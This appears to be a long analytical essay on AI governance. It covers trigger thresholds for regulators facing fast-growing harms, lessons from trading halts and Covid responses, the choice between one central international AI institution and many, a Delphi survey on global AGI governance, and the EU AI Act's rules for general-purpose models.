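A simple model gives a rough idea of how early officials need to respond. Suppose people can tolerate 100 units of harm a month from some misuse of AI. The harm doubles every 4 months, and a response takes 12 months to start working. In those 12 months the harm doubles three times, growing eightfold. If officials wait until it reaches 100, it will reach 800 before their response has any effect. To keep it to 100, they have to start when it reaches 12.5, one eighth of the tolerable level.

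In general,

trigger level = tolerable level ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time).

If the harm doubles every 7 months instead, it grows about 3.3-fold in a year, and officials can wait until it reaches about 30. The table shows the trigger as a share of the tolerable level.

| Time until the response works | Harm doubles every 4 months | Harm doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 67% |
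| 12 months | 12.5% | 30% |
| 51 months | 0.015% | 0.6% |

If a harm doubled every four months, a government that needed 51 months, as the EU did with the AI Act, would have to start when the harm was about one seven-thousandth of the tolerable level. It probably couldn't detect a harm that small. The government therefore needs a regulator that already has the legal power, staff and money to act when such a problem appears, because writing a law at that point would take too long. This is why Kolt and colleagues strongly emphasize capacity.

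A delay in reporting harm does as much damage as an equal delay in responding to it. If reports arrive six months late, a 12-month response really takes 18 months, and the trigger falls from one eighth to about one twenty-third. Requiring companies to report incidents within a week could therefore help as much as speeding up the regulator by several months.

Officials may also get the doubling time wrong. If they assume 7 months and the truth is 4, they start responding at 30 and the harm reaches about 240. If they assume 4 and the truth is 7, their response takes effect about nine months before it has to. Responding too early is usually better when the harm is permanent, but nine months of unnecessary restrictions could be worse when people can repair the damage.

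Doubling times of 4 and 7 months are close to METR's estimates for AI models' time horizons, but nobody has shown that harm grows at the same rate as ability. Harm also may not grow smoothly. If the first serious use of a dangerous ability is a catastrophe, officials will see no smaller harms beforehand and will have to rely on safety tests.

### False alarms

A low trigger also catches problems that would never have become serious. Suppose 100 problems reach 12.5 units. Twenty would keep doubling until they became disasters, and the other 80 would level off and do little damage, but officials can't tell which are which. If each response costs 1 unit of money, responding to all 100 costs 100 and prevents 20 disasters. That is worth doing if a disaster costs more than 5. If only two of the problems would become disasters, each disaster would have to cost more than 50 to justify responding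 to all 100.

Slower growth helps here too. At a seven-month doubling time, officials can wait until a problem reaches 30 before acting. If half of the harmless problems have levelled off by then, 60 problems remain, and officials act on three problems for each disaster they prevent, instead of five.

Officials can do better still by splitting the response into stages. Much of the 12 months is spent on work that barely affects companies, such as drafting an order or hiring testers. Suppose this preparation takes eight months and costs 0.1 per problem, and the final four months, when companies have to change their products, cost 0.9. With a four-month doubling time, officials start preparing when the harm reaches 12.5 and don't have to commit to the final stage until it reaches 50. If 70 of the 80 harmless problems level off before then, officials complete only 30 responses. Preparation costs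 10 and the final stage costs 27, for a total of 37 instead of 100, and the response to the 20 serious problems is just as fast.

Preparation for changing the standards could begin after an interim test result, and the decision to go ahead could depend on the final result. This seems better than either doing nothing or changing the standards immediately in response to the interim result.

Experience with Covid-19 gives mixed support for acting early. *The Israeli health system's rapid responses during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that some of Israel's fast decisions did a lot for public health, and it praises the country's vaccination programme and nationwide monitoring. It also warns that acting fast under great uncertainty has drawbacks, and notes disputes over long school closures and digital contact tracing. *Non-pharmaceutical interventions during COVID-19 in the UK and Spain* argues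 that complexity undermined restrictions across Europe. AI rules with many levels and exemptions could have the same problem.

These assessments cover whole national responses, so they don't show how much any particular trigger helped. Health officials also had case counts and a fairly good idea of how infections spread, while AI regulators have no agreed measure comparable to case counts.

### Lessons from financial markets

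Sanyal, Sharma and Dudani (2024), in *A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, use stock markets as their model. They wrote the paper for the Economic Advisory Council to India's prime minister, which states that it doesn't endorse the paper's accuracy. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists the framework as "under deliberation", so it is a proposal and not Indian law. It has five parts:

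- **Guardrails and partitions.** AI would have to stay within set limits and out of areas such as decisions about nuclear weapons. Barriers between AI systems would stop failures from spreading, like firebreaks in a forest, and would apply to every system, however safe it looked.
- **Manual overrides and authorisation chokepoints.** People could halt or redirect an AI system at key stages, and several qualified people would have to approve any high-risk action.
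- **Transparency and explainability.** Developers would release core algorithms under open licences, publish factsheets on training data and known weaknesses, and undergo regular audits.
- **Clear accountability.** The law would settle in advance who is liable for a failure, and companies would report incidents in a standard form.
- **A specialist regulator.** It would have a broad mandate, monitor systems continuously and keep a national register of algorithms.

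Traders react to prices, to news and to one another, so nobody can reliably predict what a market will do, but governments still regulate markets. Sanyal and colleagues compare many of their measures for governing AI to measures in finance. Audits of algorithms are like audits of company accounts, and guardrails are like limits on how much traders may borrow or risk. Liability would give AI developers a reason to be careful, as personal liability does for company directors. A final override is like bankruptcy law, which takes control away from people whose company can't pay its debts.

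Trading halts are an interesting comparison. American exchanges normally pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. Nobody has to predict or explain the crash. Everyone can see the number that triggers the halt, the exchanges can act at once, and the pause ends automatically.

Trading halts have a mixed record. American exchanges used them on four days in March 2020 and trading resumed each time, so the mechanism works, but nobody knows whether prices would have fallen further without them. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide halt that closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. This happened twice in the first week, and regulators then suspended the rule, partly because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before trading stopped. Sanyal and colleagues write that this general approach to regulating markets has proved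 effective over decades, but they give no data on halts or on anything else in the comparison.

A similar rule for AI might pause a company's agents if confirmed cases of unauthorised actions reached a certain rate. Regulators would need an up-to-date count that everyone accepted, and someone would have to be able to pause every copy, which is impossible if people have downloaded the model. The pause would also have to be fairly harmless, which is plausible for agents that shop or trade shares but much less so for a model that hospitals use all day. Developers might also act like the Chinese investors and rush to finish a training run when they expected a pause.

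Mint's *CAS Regulations for AI* supports the specialist regulator but argues against most of the other measures. It calls partitions virtually impossible because developers build AI in modules that many products share. Engineers could still isolate weapons or power grids, but they would have to build those systems from scratch and lose the benefits of existing AI. This is a strong objection to partitioning everything, but much weaker against isolating a few systems whose failure could kill thousands of people, where the added safety may be well worth these drawbacks.

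The column also doubts that anyone can hold a single company responsible when a product combines several companies' software. That is often true, but courts can divide damages among them. It also points out that patients may prefer an accurate program for reading scans to a less accurate one that can explain its results. Most people would probably agree if they had to choose, but an audit could measure how often the program is wrong without explaining any individual result.

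The dispute over human control is harder to resolve. The column argues that people are too slow to supervise machines. Kolt and colleagues also expect manual oversight to fail at large scale, and think automated oversight may become necessary despite its risks. Sanyal and colleagues want several people to approve high-risk actions, yet their example of a chokepoint, the trading halt, is automatic. An automatic pause gives people time to decide whether to restart. Requiring approval beforehand makes sense for an action that can wait an hour, such as changing the settings of a power station, but not for one that has to happen in a second.

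### Treating rules as experiments

Paz wants governments to treat every AI rule as provisional and to plan from the start how they would revise or withdraw it. He describes an imaginary regulator that requires bias audits and human oversight for high-risk AI in areas such as hiring. Companies respond by splitting one program into parts that each fall below the threshold for strict rules. The discrimination continues even though the paperwork passes every audit.

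This could happen even if auditors tested each part honestly. Suppose a company screens job applicants in three steps, and at each step women pass at 92% of the rate for men. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 80% as a sign of discrimination, so each step looks acceptable. But 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 is about 0.78, so the whole process falls below 80%. An auditor who compared applicants with hires would find the problem immediately. Paz's scenario is a good reason to measure the final outcome as well as the parts, though it isn't evidence that companies do this.

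It is hard to judge whether a rule has worked when the problem is growing. Suppose a harm starts at 10 and would have reached 80 after a year, but a new rule holds it to 20. The rule has prevented three quarters of the harm. An official who only compares the figures before and after will see that the harm has doubled and may repeal the rule. To avoid this, someone has to estimate what would have happened without the rule, so even a government that learns by experiment needs some forecasts.

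Paz suggests using simulations to find loopholes before a rule takes effect. He bases much of this on CAPIRE, the framework behind his comparison of AI with student dropout, which he developed from records at one Argentine university, the National University of Tucumán. Paz draws five principles from it for governing AI:

1. Use only information that would have been available when someone had to decide.
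2. Map how the parts of a system connect, instead of just sorting them into risk categories.
3. Expect different groups to respond differently to the same rule.
4. Look for causes, not just correlations.
5. Test policies in a simulation first.

The principle about information has the best support. Early versions of CAPIRE predicted dropout well only because they accidentally used facts about students that nobody could have known at the time. Without those facts, the predictions were less accurate, but staff could act on them. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by testing a trigger on old incidents with data that took months to arrive. The trigger would seem to give plenty of warning in the test, then fail in use.

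The evidence for simulation is weaker. In the simulated university, higher pass rates and looser enrolment rules helped only a little on their own, but helped much more when Paz also shortened the long chains of required courses. Some combinations kept struggling students enrolled for longer without reducing dropout. These warnings are plausible, but they come from simulated students rather than from a real university that tried the same reforms.

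Simulating AI companies would be harder without comparable records, but it could still help lawmakers find loopholes. If simulated companies are free to split up a product and many do, lawmakers have found a possible loophole, even if they don't know how many real companies would use it.

Kolt and colleagues take a similar idea from climate policy and environmental management, where officials are supposed to keep their main goals fixed while they adjust their methods to new information. They cite this as a principle and don't describe a programme where it clearly worked. They also list ways existing AI frameworks can change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls its voluntary guidance on AI risks a "living document" and reviews it regularly. The EU AI Act is difficult to amend, but officials can update some important provisions without rewriting the whole law.

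If a rule is quick to revise, the next government can often abolish it quickly. The American executive order on AI of October 2023, for example, was easy to change, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by writing the goal and the duty to act into a law, which takes longer to repeal, and letting the regulator change the technical details.

### Is this advice too vague to follow?

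Some of the advice on governing unpredictable systems is hard to disagree with but too general to tell an official what to do. Judge and Elahi conclude that regulators need a new mindset more than new tools. The *Conclusion* to AI Safety Book's chapter on complex systems recommends "flexible strategies" that people can adapt as circumstances change.

Writing for the think tank New America in 2024, LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues, in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, raise the problem themselves. They ask whether thinking about complexity can lead to specific tools, and then propose what they call a "fit, adaptive response system". It should:

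- grow quickly when something surprising happens;
- track risks at several levels, from individuals to whole societies;
- have authority that doesn't stop at national borders;
- guard against monopolies and other rapid concentrations of power;
- have scientific staff who can keep up with AI.

This is closer to a list of qualities than a plan, and some of the qualities conflict. An organisation that can expand rapidly and act across borders would itself concentrate a lot of power.

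LaForge and colleagues are also vague about how to find the points where a small push changes a whole system. Their historical example is the principle that a country must give all its trading partners the best terms it gives any of them, which helped turn many separate trade deals into a world trading order. Such points are much easier to recognise decades later than in advance. For AI, they choose computing power and training data, and they want countries to build shared centres that researchers and small companies could use. These centres might weaken the largest companies, but they could also add developers to a race that is already hard to slow down.

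Other parts of their proposal are more concrete. They support a global observatory, possibly a network of regional offices, that would assess risks, keep a database of incidents and identify the events or measurements that mean the danger has become unacceptable. They want companies to disclose in plain language how their AI products work. Voluntary standards and public pressure would form a second layer, and binding liability laws a third. They firmly oppose any law that would give AI companies general immunity from lawsuits, because court cases gradually show where the limits should be. Incident databases and liability law have long been used in other industries, so these ideas depend much less on the comparison with complex systems.

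Kolt and colleagues defend some vagueness in rules. Nobody can write a detailed rule for every possible surprise, so a general standard that leaves room for judgement may last longer. That justifies not listing every kind of evidence a regulator may consider, but it doesn't justify leaving out who has to act and by when. A regulator without a deadline can always ask for another study, causing the delay that worried Kolt and colleagues.

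A rule can be both flexible and specific. Suppose a country decides that it can tolerate 4,000 thefts a month by AI agents, that thefts could double every four months and that a full response takes a year. The rule might require the financial regulator to start preparing restrictions when banks confirm 500 thefts in a month. At 2,000, the regulator would have to impose them or publish its reasons for not doing so. The restrictions would end after six months unless the regulator renewed them. It could choose different restrictions each time and act earlier if it had other evidence.

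The figures in this rule could easily be wrong, and companies would have a reason to argue about what counts as a theft by an AI agent. But people could at least see that the figures were wrong and correct them, which they couldn't do with advice to be adaptive.

The observatory that LaForge and colleagues support could propose numbers like these for the whole world, but they don't specify who would have to act when a number was reached. If governments waited until then to settle that question, the time they spent arguing would add to the response time.

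## Should one institution be in charge, or many?

When a danger signal appears, somebody needs the authority to act on it. For AI, that could be a national regulator, a group of allied governments or a new UN agency. Governments have tried both a central institution and many separate ones for trade, the environment and weapons, so there is some history to learn from.

### Regime complexes and polycentric governance

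In international relations, a *regime* is the set of rules, norms and procedures that countries share on a subject. A *regime complex* is a set of overlapping institutions on one subject with no clear hierarchy among them. In 2004, Kal Raustiala and David Victor described the regime complex for the genetic material in plants. One agreement gave each country rights over the plants on its territory, another set up a system for sharing crop seeds, and trade rules protected patents on new varieties. A plant breeder could be subject to all three, and nobody had the authority to decide which took precedence.

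*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses a slightly different definition, which requires at least three regimes with overlapping members and some potential for trouble between them. AI governance seems to fit both definitions. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) describes current arrangements as new, varied and partly overlapping.

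Polycentric governance is governance by many independent decision-makers that adjust to one another. People who use the term usually think such an arrangement can work well, whereas "regime complex" only describes what exists. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom applied the idea to climate change in 2010. On this view, cities, regions and countries can start reducing emissions without waiting for a global treaty, try different policies and copy the ones that work. For AI, one country might license developers, another might require them to buy insurance, and a third might wait to see which policy worked better. This approach is much less attractive if one country's failed experiment can harm all the others.

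### Power and cost

Cihon and colleagues studied the history of international institutions for lessons about governing AI. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree, with trade governance highly centralised and environmental governance much less so. They don't recommend a particular body, and what they call a central institution could cover only part of the subject, such as military AI or computing hardware. Their historical cases are illustrations, so they are better evidence of how an institution can succeed or fail than of how often it does.

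The first argument for centralising is that a single institution can have more political power. The main example is the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules carry so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Environmental agreements have no such central authority. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying gases with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly three decades to agree on how to correct this.

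Cihon and colleagues think a strong institution for governing AI, with good forecasters, could act earlier on problems that cross several fields. They are particularly concerned about *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. They found in 2020 that international law didn't clearly cover it.

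But someone who wanted trade sanctions to protect forests would see the WTO's influence as a problem. A powerful AI agency that cared mostly about extinction could likewise discourage labour or privacy bodies from making their own rules on AI.

Their second reason is the money and staff time that many separate institutions require. Hundreds of environmental agreements, many of them overlapping, have their own meetings, reports and staff. If ten AI bodies each held three week-long meetings a year, a country would have to send someone to 30 weeks of meetings. The United States could send a different specialist to each, but a small country with one AI diplomat would have to choose which to attend. Campaign groups have the same difficulty.

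Chesterman cites a 2024 UN count of participation in the seven most important AI governance initiatives. Only the seven G7 members had joined all of them, while at least a hundred countries had joined none. Cost explains only part of this gap, since groups like the G7 choose their own members. A single body would be cheaper for countries to attend, but it would also give companies a single place to lobby.

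### Speed and brittleness

Central institutions take a long time to build. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the trade round that began in Uruguay in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. The two rounds are not fully comparable, because the later one also created the WTO and wrote rules for services and intellectual property. Still, 91 months is long enough for the length of tasks that AI models can do to double 13 times, if it keeps doubling every seven months.

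Cihon and colleagues write that agreement on a new technology is especially slow when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when some states or companies know much more than others. Both are true of AI. Small groups of like-minded countries can often move faster, particularly if they don't insist on a formal treaty.

A central institution can also be brittle, meaning it can't adapt when circumstances change. The International Labour Organization struggled to reform its rule-making in the 1990s. Critics accused the World Health Organization of letting companies influence its response to the 2009 flu pandemic. An AI agency with an old, narrow mandate might be similarly unprepared for high-level machine intelligence, which could quickly change which risks matter most.

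Cihon and colleagues add that a group of separate institutions fails as badly as a single one only if all of them fail at once. If each institution has a 20% chance of failing within ten years, independently of the others, the chance that five institutions all fail in that time is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

However, this comparison is right only if each body can prevent a catastrophe when the others fail, for example if any of the five can stop the same dangerous training run. If each guards against a different catastrophe, such as an engineered virus or a cyberattack, one failure is enough, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Five such bodies are much safer than one only if specialising makes each of them much less likely to fail.

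### Strict rules or wide membership

Treaty negotiators have to trade the strictness of the rules against the number of countries willing to join. In the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, they settled for national pledges with few legal obligations, partly so that the American president could join without Senate approval, but the United States later left. This trade-off would be severe for a central AI body, because its main attraction is that it would be both powerful and universal.

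Cihon and colleagues expect the leading AI states to resist strict rules, as powerful states have done with landmines and cyberwarfare. In 2018, Canada and France made a modest proposal for an international panel on AI, but the United States vetoed even that at the G7 in 2019, and the talks moved to the OECD.

The number of countries in a treaty on frontier models matters much less than how much frontier training those countries do and how strict the treaty is. Suppose a strict treaty would reduce the risk from its members' training runs by 60%, and a weak one would reduce it by 10%. If every country joins the weak treaty, total risk falls by 10%. If only three countries join the strict one, but they do 90% of the world's frontier training, total risk falls by 54%. If the largest of the three, with 60% of all training, refuses to join, the reduction drops to 18%. The strict treaty reduces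 risk more than the weak one as long as its members do more than a sixth of the training and the work doesn't move to non-members.

A treaty on frontier training could work with very few members, but they would have to include the countries with the most to lose from it. One way to get those countries to join is to split the subject into several treaties. Cihon and colleagues discuss a proposal for separate military AI treaties on testing, legal responsibility and limits on use, so that a powerful country could accept one without accepting all.

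### Forum shopping and coordination

When several institutions deal with the same subject, countries can choose the one that suits them. This practice, called *forum shopping*, usually favours powerful countries. For example, rich countries didn't want the UN's trade and development body to handle intellectual property, so they pushed the issue to a specialised agency and later to the WTO, despite protests from poorer countries.

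Weaker players can also seek out a forum that suits them. Campaigners frustrated by slow talks on landmines helped move them to a new forum, which produced the Ottawa treaty of 1997. The treaty banned the weapons outright, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Some campaigners have threatened to move talks on autonomous weapons in the same way. Cihon and colleagues worry that forum shopping could delay or weaken rules on high-level machine intelligence, where time may be short. Companies can also choose which forums to take part in. Leading AI firms sat on the OECD's expert group but seemed less interested in the UN's forum on internet governance.

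It is less clear whether one institution coordinates policy better than many. Rules are less likely to contradict each other when a single body makes them. But separate bodies sometimes coordinate by themselves, and Cihon and colleagues compare them to a complex adaptive system for this reason. For example, several international organisations have tried to reduce greenhouse gas emissions in their own fields, often at the request of members of the UN climate convention. Many separate trade agreements also eventually came together in the WTO, although this took decades.

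AI bodies may not have decades, and they will also find it hard to avoid interfering with each other's work. A rule on computing power affects almost every use of AI, so an agency that restricted chips for military reasons would change what hospitals and universities could do with AI.

### Locking in a bad design

Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation." It could attract attention and money without achieving much, and governments could use it as a reason to reject proposals for a better one. If it failed publicly, people might give up on international AI governance. Early design choices can also persist after circumstances change. The Kyoto Protocol borrowed its system of targets and timetables from the Montreal Protocol, which had taken it from a treaty on air pollution, and most countries still make climate pledges in that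 form.

Members can reduce this danger by agreeing to renegotiate at set times, adding new parts to a treaty as needed, or letting powers expire unless renewed. But opponents could use the same clauses to end a good agency, just as they could misuse national rules that are quick to revise.

Cihon and colleagues therefore advised governments to watch the existing institutions before building a central one, checking whether their rules conflicted, whether they tried to work together, and whether anyone was filling the gaps. This is sensible, but they don't say how much conflict would justify a change. Six years later, Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (2026) describes governance networks that are still multiplying and a policy field that still needs mapping. Waiting can also lock in a bad design, because every new body acquires staff, members and a reason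 to protect its role.

### What the Millennium Project's panel thought

The Millennium Project asked people from 65 countries to rate how effective five models of global governance would be, from very low to very high. It used a Real-Time Delphi, an online expert survey in which participants see others' answers and may revise their own until the survey closes. The survey ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023.

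| Model | High or very high | Share | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of governments, companies and others, using narrow AI systems to help it govern | 90 of 179 | 50% | 20% |
| UN AGI agency, with some work left to existing UN and trade bodies | 85 of 184 | 46% | 24% |
| Decentralised emergence of AGI that nobody owns | 84 of 187 | 45% | 25% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few centres under international supervision | 75 of 180 | 42% | 36% |
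| UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 78 of 190 | 41% | 26% |

This ranking is weak, and the top and bottom models are only 9 percentage points apart. Even if the participants had been a random sample of experts, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way for each share in the third column (for the first model, 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 179) ≈ 0.073) and about 10 points for the difference between two shares. The same people rated several models, so comparing each person's own ratings might give a more precise answer, but the Project published only totals.

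The participants weren't a random sample either. The Project's branches and contacts recruited them, and they decided for themselves whether to answer. About 39% came from Europe and 3% from Africa, and 76% of those who gave their gender were men. A margin of error doesn't account for any of this. The Project also reports that 338 people signed in, but the 229 who answered at least one question and the 113 who answered none add up to 342. This mistake is too small to change the results.

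The wording of the questions matters more. Four of the first six were about what a UN AGI agency should do or require, and they came before any question about whether such an agency would work. Participants could also rate more than one model highly, and many must have, because the five shares add up to about 224%. Some who commented on decentralised AGI wrote that it would happen whatever governments did, so some high ratings may have been predictions rather than recommendations.

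The clearest difference, in the last column, is that participants were much more doubtful about putting chips under international supervision (36%) than about the first model (20%). This gap is too large to be just sampling error. In their comments, they objected that the most powerful chips were hard to define, that the centres would attract hackers, and that countries outside the treaty could carry on anyway.

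Earlier in the survey, 49% of respondents gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to clearly separating the rules for AGI from those for narrow AI. Yet the proposed agency with a division for each got the lowest share of high ratings. Several respondents thought the two divisions would argue over borderline cases. The proposal also put frontier models in the narrow AI division, although these are the models most likely to become AGI. If one did, officials would have to agree that it had changed category and then transfer it to new supervisors, at about the time it became most dangerous.

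The UN agency that the Project had in mind would leave national governments to license AGI developers, and would certify that each country's licensing procedure was good enough. One participant compared this to aviation, where countries license their own pilots and inspect their own aircraft while a UN body coordinates the rules. Another wanted the agency to step in only where citizens and states couldn't regulate themselves. Under this arrangement, one institution would set standards and many would enforce them. Its weakness is that if a country issued licences too easily, the agency could refuse to certify it but might be unable to stop its developers.

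### The case for a dedicated UN body

Supporters of a UN agency had been campaigning for some time. In the Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), 230 signatories called for a group of willing countries to draft a UN convention on AI, which could lead to a specialised agency. In May 2025, Jerome Glenn's expert panel made its own proposals to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly. The Council, made up of former Assembly presidents, can advise governments but can't commit them to anything. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) likens it to Britain's House of Lords.

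The panel included Stuart Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue. In The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), the panel recommended a special session of the General Assembly, a global observatory and a system for certifying safe AGI. It also wanted the UN to consider a convention and an international agency. The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence*, which draws on the panel's report, lists only a feasibility study for the agency. Because Glenn also runs the Millennium Project, the panel's report isn't independent support for the ideas in the Delphi study, though the other members' agreement gives them some support.

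The panel's argument depends heavily on timing. According to The Millennium Project (2025), its members agreed that AGI might well arrive within five years. The panel's report, UNCPGA (2025), sets a lower bar for AGI than the Delphi study did. It includes any AI that equals or exceeds human performance on most cognitive tasks, even if it cannot edit its own code. An agency that used this definition would have to start work sooner.

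The report also warns that if AGI stays in the hands of a few countries, companies or elite groups, they could gain lasting monopolies over intelligence, innovation and production (quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Work must begin today on forging international agreements on global governance*). That is a good argument for giving other countries a say, but it less clearly supports having one agency, since someone could take that over too.

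The Club of Rome article compares AGI with nuclear weapons, where shared fear of an arms race led to agreements. It proposes a *framework convention*, in which countries first agree on general aims and then negotiate detailed protocols. Governments did this for the ozone layer, with a convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. This approach deals fairly well with two of the problems Cihon and colleagues describe. Many countries can join the convention even if fewer accept the strict protocols, and negotiators can replace a bad protocol without starting again.

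It deals less well with speed. The IAEA, the usual model for an AI agency, opened in July 1957, about three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953. An AGI agency that moved as fast from May 2025 would open around the end of 2028, within the panel's five years. But the IAEA got its broadest inspection powers only after the non-proliferation treaty of 1968. If an AGI agency also had to wait another decade after opening for the right to inspect anything, it would probably be too late on the panel's timetable.

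The UN General Assembly has so far set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*), but neither body licenses or inspects developers.

### The case for staying plural

Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on centralisation, published a book in 2025, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*. The paper left the choice between one institution and many open, but the book favours many. Rayón-Viña (2026) summarises Maas's reasons in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*. Institutions for trade, human rights, aviation and other fields already cover parts of AI, so any new body will have to fit among them. Maas also thinks that a system with many centres adapts better to fast technical change. Other defenders add that it lets countries test different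 responses and makes it harder for one interest group to capture everything.

In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, Maas argues that international governance can work without a central, worldwide treaty. His book offers a method for people who have to work with the existing institutions. They find out where a proposed regime comes from and whether it is politically possible, map the institutions already in place, and track whether these are becoming more integrated or more fragmented. They then judge how that affects effectiveness and legitimacy, and look for ways to improve the whole system.

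A government using this method might find that a bank has to report an AI accident to its financial regulator, a hospital to its health ministry and a developer to a third office, all in different formats. It could keep the offices separate but have them use one form and share the results, which is quicker than founding an agency and possibly just as useful. But Rayón-Viña doubts that many public administrations have the staff for this kind of analysis, and thinks Maas gives too little attention to who gains and loses from each reform.

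Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* takes a firmer position than Maas. It calls efforts to consolidate international AI governance "premature and ill-suited" to such new and complex problems, and it sees the present variety as a benefit. It mentions opponents of this view, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's founders, who have called for a body like the IAEA. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI governance is the new normal* also accepts fragmentation, and draws attention to the hospitals, banks and cities that use AI.

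The argument from flexibility is plausible for those uses, where countries can learn from each other's mistakes. It is weaker for a dangerous frontier model, because at least one member of the system must be able to stop the model, and having many members doesn't guarantee that. The choice between one institution and many is also more limited than the debate suggests. If governments founded a UN AGI agency, it would join a regime complex that already includes the OECD, the EU and national regulators, and it would be in charge only if they agreed to follow it.

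### Who has the power to build it?

Chesterman, who admires much of Maas's book, thinks nobody can separate the design of an institution from the question of who holds power. He counted more than 400 uses of "we" in the book, a word that can hide the difference between people who want global governance and people who could bring it about, mainly the leaders of a few states and companies. Chesterman is not hostile to international institutions; he was the principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI when it was drafting its 2024 report.

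His evidence includes the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024. In it, governments committed to making their digital laws comply with international law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. At the same summit, he writes, there was no support for an ambitious new AI institution and no money to fund one.

States have some power over AI development. The United States has limited other countries' ability to train frontier models by restricting exports of advanced chips. But this power depends on who is in office. In January 2025 the Biden administration also adopted controls on the weights of some advanced models, and its successor declined to enforce them.

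The recent history of the WTO supports Chesterman's point. Cihon and colleagues call it the best example of a strong central institution, and they acknowledge that it had American backing. Its appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A central AI agency that depended on the United States or China for chips, data or inspectors could stop working in the same way. But this isn't a reason to prefer many institutions, because they would also need the cooperation of powerful states and companies, and they may be easier to ignore.

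Chesterman also argues that major changes in world institutions need a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the UN followed the Second, and the IAEA followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He recognises the Montreal Protocol as a case of swift action, so this is a tendency and not a law. If he is right, the most useful work on an AI agency may be to have a good design ready for when governments suddenly want one. But if the first real crisis is irreversible, an agency created in response may come too late.

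### One domain or two?

In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) thinks AGI is two subjects. Both sides of the debate assume it is one, and a regime complex governs only one subject. Companies sell "low" AGI to the public, and regulators, engineers and campaigners talk to each other about its specific problems. Armies and intelligence services develop "high" AGI in secret and think mostly about what their enemies might do. Max expects overlapping institutions to work tolerably well for low AGI. For high AGI, he sees no real regime, only opposed camps such as NATO and China's military.

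If this is correct, a single institution for all AGI is not feasible, however well designed. Governments could still cooperate on commercial standards for years while competing over military systems. Max borrows the idea from a 2020 study of the EU and Russia, which found that energy trade and academic exchanges had survived a deep political conflict.

That example is out of date. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU banned most imports of Russian oil and bought far less Russian gas, so a security conflict can destroy commercial cooperation. Secretive rivals can also sometimes build institutions together. In 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases.

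Max recognises that the line between the two domains is also blurred. He describes governments trying to move commercial technology into the security domain, as the United States did with advanced chips in 2022. Chesterman mentions a public dispute in 2026 between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic over the military's use of Claude, a commercial model. Anthropic's chief executive didn't want it used for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance.

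Max is right, however, that military AGI is a serious gap. The Millennium Project's questions about licensing covered only non-military AGI, and a participant asked how a civilian agency could control the spread of AGI among military ones. If a company sells the same model to a bank and an army, an agency that inspects the bank's version will also learn something about the army's. But the agency will learn nothing about a model that a government trains in secret, and only an agreement between the rival governments could let anyone inspect it.

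## Should rules attach to general capability or to particular uses?

When a bank and an army buy the same model, lawmakers can write rules for the model itself or for what each customer does with it. The EU's AI Act contains both kinds of rule, in separate chapters that apply to different companies from different dates. (It exempts systems used only for military purposes, so the army's copy is mostly outside it.)

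### The EU's rules for models

The capability rules cover *general-purpose models*. The Act's definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII*, requires a model to display "significant generality", to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and to be suitable for many different products. It doesn't specify how wide the range must be, so the European Commission's guidelines normally count a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above the 10²³ threshold and another 126 that might be.

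The EU AI Act requires developers of all general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data (Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026)). Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the current text of the European Commission's *Article 51* defines as those with "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The developer of a model above the threshold can try to show that the model's actual abilities pose no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025)).

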